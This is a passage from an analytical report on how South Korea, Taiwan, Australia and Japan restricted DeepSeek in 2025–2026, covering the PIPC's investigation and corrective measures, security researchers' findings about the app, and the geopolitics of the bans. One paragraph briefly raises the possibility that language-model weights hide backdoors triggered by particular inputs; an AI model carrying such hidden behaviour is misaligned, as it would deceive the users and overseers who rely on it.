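| Compliance with the PIPC's stronger protection measures for AI services | Improvement | DeepSeek had agreed to comply and had added a training opt-out |
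| Identification and deletion of children's data | Improvement | Age check in place; no report of deletion |
| Better security across its data systems | Improvement | Several known weaknesses repaired |
| A domestic representative | Improvement | A law firm had acted as agent since 10 February |

The last item is puzzling, because DeepSeek already had an agent. The PIPC may have wanted a more permanent representative than one appointed to handle the inspection, and Nam said the commission would use the representative to monitor compliance more closely.

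DeepSeek published its Korean privacy policy on 28 April, and the app returned to the Apple and Google stores the same day. The policy now had a supplement for South Korea, in which the company promised to follow Korean law when processing personal data. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes this as partial acceptance of the recommendations. A PIPC official told the newspaper that the agency had not yet verified that the prompts held by Volcano Engine had been deleted, and could do so only after receiving the relevant materials.

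The app therefore returned before the PIPC knew whether DeepSeek had carried out one of its three corrective recommendations. This could happen because the PIPC had not ordered the suspension and so had no order to lift. Nam had said four days earlier that a company that accepted and implemented the recommendations should be able to decide when to resume, and he believed DeepSeek would then meet Korean legal standards. The PIPC could check the deletion later, and if DeepSeek had accepted the recommendation, it would have the force of an order.

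DeepSeek had its own reasons to settle quickly. Ko said in March that the company considered the Korean market important. Christakis and Raj point to the PIPC's sustained engagement with the company and its record of tough enforcement, which made the threat of consequences credible. The fines in the AliExpress and Kakao Pay cases support this explanation. The reported measures against DeepSeek included no fine. The corrections were also fairly easy to make. DeepSeek had to translate and expand a policy, add some controls and stop sending prompts to one supplier, but it did not have to move its servers or stop serving Koreans from China.

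The settlement did not address the ministries' concerns. Korean users now received notice and could refuse to have their data sent to China, but data that did go there was still subject to Chinese law. DeepSeek could therefore satisfy the privacy regulator and still be unsuitable for a defence ministry's computers.

### Compliance after April 2025

The PIPC gave a further account of the case on 27 November 2025, in the final round of a competition for good examples of public administration. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* describes this account as an investigation finding that covered the voluntary suspension and the corrective measures, and marks the case as concluded. The account is weaker evidence of compliance than a published audit because the PIPC had every reason to present the case as a success in the competition.

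Two weeks later the PIPC reported on how well companies had followed its decisions. Of 108 corrective orders, recommendations and publication orders with deadlines in the first half of 2025, companies and institutions had carried out 103 or submitted plans to do so (Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025)). The report does not name DeepSeek, and its total includes plans as well as completed measures, so it does not confirm that Volcano Engine's copies of the prompts were deleted. There is no known public confirmation that they were.

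DeepSeek also came up in the PIPC's annual evaluation of prominent services' privacy policies, which began in 2024 and included generative AI in 2025. Foreign generative AI providers averaged 28.3 points for the appropriateness of their policies, compared with 44.6 for Korean providers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* (2026). Some policies identified the recipients of data only as "partners" or "service providers", and some services explained users' rights only in English.

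DeepSeek was among the companies with a poor rating, and the PIPC then checked how they answered users' questions. It found that DeepSeek had replied to Korean users in Chinese and Tesla Korea had replied in English. The Korean AI company Wrtn had not replied at all, while OpenAI and Nike had directed callers to email addresses where messages went unanswered. On 9 September 2026, the PIPC recommended improvements to the five companies, as reported in NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026).

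This was less serious than sending prompts to an undisclosed company, but it affects whether the April 2025 changes work in practice. DeepSeek's Korean policy gives users the right to refuse transfers and have their data deleted, and users who write to exercise those rights need to be able to read the reply.

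## Whether the measures answered DeepSeek's conduct or its country

China's government answered South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, in much the same terms as it answered the countries that banned DeepSeek. On 6 February 2025, Yonhap asked about the blocks in South Korean ministries and similar moves elsewhere. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun objected to governments overstretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. He added that China's government had never asked, and would never ask, anyone to collect or store data illegally (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2025*, 2025). Guo repeated the complaint about politicisation on 17 February, when the PIPC announced the download suspension, according to The Korea Times' *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance*.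 He made both points again on 24 April, when the PIPC published its findings, according to MLex's *China denies data collection, storage requests amid South Korea's DeepSeek allegations* (2025).

Guo's denial covers only illegal collection. A demand under the National Intelligence Law would be legal in China, so the denial could be true even if such demands occur. It also did not address the PIPC's allegation in April that the company had made undisclosed transfers. The PIPC had not accused the Chinese state of anything.

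A month after Australia's ban, the Chinese ambassador there, Xiao Qian, said that countries restricting DeepSeek on security grounds were politicising trade and holding back technological progress (Chambers (2025), in *Beijing envoy's AI 'overstretch'*). Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Beijing-controlled Global Times that Australia was following American agencies out of "ideological discrimination". He argued that if the worry were really technological, Australia would also have blocked OpenAI and other American companies that had integrated with DeepSeek (his remarks are quoted in Information Age's *China slams Australia over DeepSeek ban*).

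Some critics had no connection to Beijing. Anton van den Hengel, who directs a research centre at the University of Adelaide's Australian Institute for Machine Learning, said the app was banned "because it comes from China, not because of anything particular that it does". His comment appears in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025), a collection of statements from Australian academics, most of whom supported the ban.

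### Origin or conduct

Taiwan openly gave DeepSeek's origin as a reason. The Ministry of Digital Affairs introduced its concerns about data transmission and leaks with the words "Since DeepSeek AI is a Chinese product". Van den Hengel was talking about Australia, but his description fits Taiwan well.

Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, denied that DeepSeek's origin had decided the matter and called the approach "country-agnostic". Justin Bassi, the head of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, shared the government's worry about DeepSeek but disputed this phrase. He said there was good reason to worry about Chinese applications in particular, because Chinese laws compel companies to share data with the intelligence services (Packham (2025), in *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers*). Bassi seems to be right. Burke could fairly say that Australia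 would apply the same test to any country, and the later ban on Russia's Kaspersky supports him, but the test depends on which state can give the company orders.

Kai Riemer, a professor at the University of Sydney, defended Australia's ban by arguing that government data should not be stored outside secure Australian systems, whether in China or anywhere else. A rule that followed this principle regardless of origin would also exclude an American chatbot that stored its data outside Australia, but Australia's direction named only DeepSeek. India's finance ministry came closer to such a rule on 29 January 2025, when it advised officials to avoid AI tools on office devices and named both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, as Christakis and Raj report.

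The PIPC's case was about conduct. Nam Seok's complaint, as Korea JoongAng Daily reported it, was about notice and consent rather than sending data abroad, which ChatGPT also does. The PIPC had recently fined a Korean company, Kakao Pay, in a case about undisclosed transfers, so it did not apply the rule only to foreign companies. Italy's regulator had likewise temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy failures much like those it later found in DeepSeek.

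One test of whether a measure answered DeepSeek's conduct or its country is whether the company could have had it lifted by changing its conduct. In South Korea, the app returned after DeepSeek disclosed its data transfers, translated its privacy policy and stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. DeepSeek had no comparable way to satisfy Taiwan or Australia, because even a flawless privacy policy would leave the company in Hangzhou and subject to Chinese law. The South Korean ministries that blocked DeepSeek on their own computers were closer to Taiwan and Australia in this respect.

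Van den Hengel was therefore right about Taiwan and mostly right about Australia. Australia's direction cited extensive data collection, but ChatGPT collects similar data. But "ideological discrimination" is a poor description of either ban, because a company's location affects who can demand its data.

### Legal exposure without proof of access

None of the four governments published proof that the Chinese state had obtained data from DeepSeek. Neither Taiwan's later app inspection nor the PIPC's inquiry traced data as far as the Chinese state. Australia acted on unreleased advice from its intelligence agencies. The agencies may have had stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot give it weight without seeing it.

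The case for the bans therefore depends on whether legal exposure is reason enough. Dana McKay, a senior lecturer at RMIT University in Melbourne, argued that it is. In RMIT's *DeepSeek blocked on government devices*, she acknowledged that OpenAI collects similar data, but said that OpenAI gives it to governments only to comply with the law, typically where someone may have committed a crime. She said the Chinese government can also obtain data for economic or social reasons. In her statement to the Science Media Centre, she added that Australia can legislate on American companies' data practices but would need diplomacy to deal with Chinese companies.

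There is also a practical argument for acting without proof of access. Chinese law requires those who help intelligence agencies to keep the work secret, so proof might never emerge even if access were routine, and a government that insisted on proof would in effect be accepting the risk.

The argument is hard to limit to DeepSeek, because it applies to every Chinese company that holds foreigners' data. Alastair MacGibbon of the security company CyberCX readily accepted this. He told Packham that Australia should stop playing "whack-a-mole" with individual products and restrict software and devices connected to China more broadly, including internet-connected cars. George Buchanan of RMIT also thought a ban on a single tool was weak, but he wanted a general policy on the security of government data instead of a series of targeted bans.

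Australia did not extend its government ban on DeepSeek to power and telecommunications networks. On 5 February officials gave critical infrastructure operators "strong encouragement" to keep DeepSeek off their systems, but the government chose not to use its legal powers to require it. The opposition spokesman James Paterson said that an app too risky for public servants was hardly safe for infrastructure. Bassi suggested that the government might respond that official communications are especially valuable to Beijing, but he doubted that this could justify leaving infrastructure out.

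Legal exposure seems a sufficient reason for a government to bar its own staff from using a product, because a government can turn down a supplier without proving wrongdoing and officials had other chatbots to choose from. It would be a weaker reason to stop private citizens from using the product, since they would lose a free service because of a harm that was only possible. All four governments left DeepSeek's website open to the public.

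### What outside researchers found

Three findings by private security companies in early 2025 are the best-known technical evidence about DeepSeek's conduct. Two came out on 5 and 6 February, after Taiwan and Australia had restricted its use.

The cloud security company Wiz found the most serious lapse. It mapped about 30 of DeepSeek's internet-facing subdomains and noticed two unusual open ports, which led to a database that anyone could query without a password. One table held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January 2025, including users' chat history in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz's researchers listed the database's contents but, for ethical reasons, did not run more intrusive queries. They did not establish how many users' chats were exposed or whether anyone else had found them first. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported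 it.

This was carelessness, and it exposed users to anyone, anywhere, who looked. A start-up in any country could make the same mistake. But governments deciding what their staff may use have better evidence of this danger than of secret orders from Beijing.

NowSecure (2025), which sells security testing for mobile apps, ran the DeepSeek app on real iPhones and inspected its code and traffic. The developers had switched off an Apple protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data unencrypted. When a user first opened the app, it sent some registration and device details unencrypted, so anyone on the network could read or alter them. The app also used an outdated encryption method with a key written into its code, and it left usernames and passwords in a file that someone with the unlocked phone might recover.

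NowSecure's summary includes "prompt data" among the information at risk, but the unencrypted requests it shows contain device details. The chat addresses it lists use encrypted connections. NowSecure tested only one version of the app and had not analysed the Android version.

The iPhone app also sent data to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud platform. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was only renting a cloud service or sharing more with ByteDance. One of the Volcano Engine addresses led to a server in the United States registered to an American telecommunications company, so the traffic alone could not show where the data ended up. The PIPC learned more because it could ask DeepSeek for documents.

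The third finding was code on DeepSeek's web login page that pointed to China Mobile, the state-owned telecommunications company. Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, discovered the code, and two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, confirmed it was there at the Associated Press's request. Neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile in test logins from North America, and they did not examine the mobile app (Tau (2025), in *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*). Reardon concluded that the connection probably worked for some users or some login methods. The code could be an ordinary way for China Mobile's customers to sign in, but nobody showed this, and DeepSeek did not reply to questions.

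These findings suggest that DeepSeek's security did not keep up with its growth. They support keeping its app off official phones, but none shows the Chinese state reading anyone's data.

### The same prompt by app, website and local copy

Van den Hengel also said that people should distinguish the app from the model. For example, an official who wants DeepSeek to shorten a confidential draft on tariffs could paste it into the app on a work phone, the website on a work computer, or a copy of R1 that the ministry runs from the open weights on a machine with no internet connection.

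| | App on a work phone | Website on a work computer | Open weights on an offline computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives the draft** | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Nobody outside the ministry |
| **Taiwan** | Ban applies | Ban applies | Ban probably applies; research bodies can seek approval |
| **Australia** | Ban applies | Ban applies | Unclear federally; Victoria and South Australia exempt some local models |
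| **Japan** | Consult two agencies first | Consult two agencies first | Consult two agencies first, on a plain reading |
| **South Korea** | Ministry blocks apply; the PIPC also stopped new downloads for ten weeks | Ministry blocks apply; the PIPC's suspension did not | Neither access blocks nor the suspension would stop it |

The app carries the most risk. When an official types a draft into it, DeepSeek receives the text along with details of the phone, and the app may have access to other material on the device, such as the clipboard. Using the website avoids installing anything but still sends the draft to China, so a rule that only removed the app would leave the main danger in place. This is presumably why Australia's direction covers web services. None of the device bans applies to an official who types the same draft into a personal phone at home.

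The offline copy sends nothing to DeepSeek, so the company would have no draft to hand over if China ordered it to. This also answers part of Liu's objection. When an American company runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers, the prompts go to that company instead of DeepSeek, so Australia could choose not to restrict it without contradicting its concern about data in China.

NowSecure recommended self-hosting as an alternative to the app but warned that the model's built-in censorship would remain unless someone customised it. That censorship might affect a briefing on Taiwan but not a summary of a tariff paper. Suranga Seneviratne, a security lecturer at the University of Sydney, mentioned another possible risk, that language models contain backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

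Van den Hengel thought that people would already have found any code in the model that did something unethical. This argument is more reassuring about the software that runs the model, which engineers can read and monitor for outgoing connections, than about the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. The US Department of Energy evidently wanted to exclude the risk from the weights too. Christakis and Raj describe an August 2025 University of Idaho notice, based on the department's requirements, that extended the ban covering department-owned devices to downloadable open-weight models.

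### What the measures achieved

South Korea obtained changes from DeepSeek in about ten weeks, while Italy's block was still in force a year after it began. When the Italian regulator asked for information on 28 January 2025, DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores and was not subject to EU privacy law. The regulator found that Italians could still use the website and ordered the company to stop processing their data.

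Christakis and Raj attribute the difference mainly to leverage. In the Kakao Pay case, for example, the PIPC had gone beyond fines and ordered the destruction of AI models. They also suggest that the Korean market may have mattered more to DeepSeek than any single European one. Their third reason, South Korea's stronger rules on local representatives, is less convincing because those rules were strengthened only in April 2025, after DeepSeek had appointed an agent, added a training opt-out and submitted a new policy.

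Leverage is a plausible explanation, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The company had fewer than 200 employees when R1 came out, as Christakis and Raj acknowledge, and may have been overwhelmed. It also complied in Europe when the demand was small and clear. On 21 May 2025 the Greek regulator ordered it to appoint an EU representative, and it did so within a week. Most of the PIPC's demands were also small and clear.

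Taiwan and Australia did not ask DeepSeek to change, so their bans work only if officials stop using it. Australian agencies had to report their compliance to the home affairs department, but no overall results are known to be public.

There is little evidence about the wider public. Researchers at Microsoft, which sells competing AI products, estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, and found low use in North America and Europe. No comparable figures are known for Taiwan, South Korea, Australia or Japan. The PIPC's estimate of about 50,000 daily users in South Korea predates the suspension, so it does not show what happened afterwards. Australia's ban did not apply to the public, and the app was still at the top of Apple's chart just after the ban, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. Chart positions reflect downloads more than regular use.

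Even if use in the four countries turned out to be low, the bans might not be the cause. People there could easily use ChatGPT and other rivals, while DeepSeek did best where American services were restricted or expensive. Employers also restricted DeepSeek, including Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, SK hynix, Hyundai and the four main banking groups in South Korea, and the telecommunications companies Telstra, Optus and TPG in Australia. Some may have been following their governments, but others may have reached the same view independently. To isolate the effect of a ban, researchers would need usage data from before and after it, and from a similar country without one.

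Christakis and Raj also cite a 960% rise in worldwide downloads of DeepSeek's models from the Hugging Face platform in the nine months after R1's release. They treat this as a sign that regulation failed to slow the company globally. But the downloads were of open weights, which mostly interest developers, and none of the four governments tried to stop the public from downloading them.

### The geopolitical setting

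Taiwan's conflict with China influenced its ban. The Taipei Times linked the island's long-standing wariness of Chinese technology to Beijing's claim of sovereignty and its military threats, and a governing-party legislator cited the threat from Beijing as a reason to act faster than other countries. President Lai Ching-te warned about Chinese AI models in November 2025, after the National Security Bureau's inspection (TVBS News, *Taiwan identifies Chinese AI cybersecurity threats*, 2025). For Taiwan, a chatbot that repeats Beijing's position on the island is a security problem regardless of how it handles users' data.

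American influence is harder to establish. Australia, Japan and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States, and Taiwan depends on it for arms. American agencies also restricted DeepSeek first. The US Navy told its personnel on 24 January not to use DeepSeek, citing concerns about the model's "origin and usage", and the Pentagon began blocking access on 28 January. NASA prohibited it on 31 January, the day Taiwan's digital ministry announced its ban. A week later, members of Congress introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from all federal devices, but the bill had not passed by January 2026. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor, claimed to have "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data.

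The order of events is consistent with Liu's claim that Australia followed Washington but does not prove it. No published document shows the United States asking any of the four governments to act. All four could read DeepSeek's privacy policy themselves, and most governments that worried about it did so within the same two weeks. The allies also chose quite different measures. Japan only issued guidance, and South Korea's regulator let the app return while American agencies kept their bans. The one documented case of foreign consultation in South Korea involved European privacy regulators.

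China's reaction also varied. Its ambassador publicly criticised Australia, but South Korea's foreign ministry said in February that China had not officially complained about the suspension, according to The Korea Times. China may find a measure based on specific breaches easier to tolerate than a ban based on Chinese laws, though the ministry's remark is not enough to show that this explains the difference.

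The US State Department's campaign over the alleged copying of American models began only in 2026, so it cannot explain decisions made in early 2025. The campaign also concerns how developers built their models, which doesn't affect where officials' prompts are sent.
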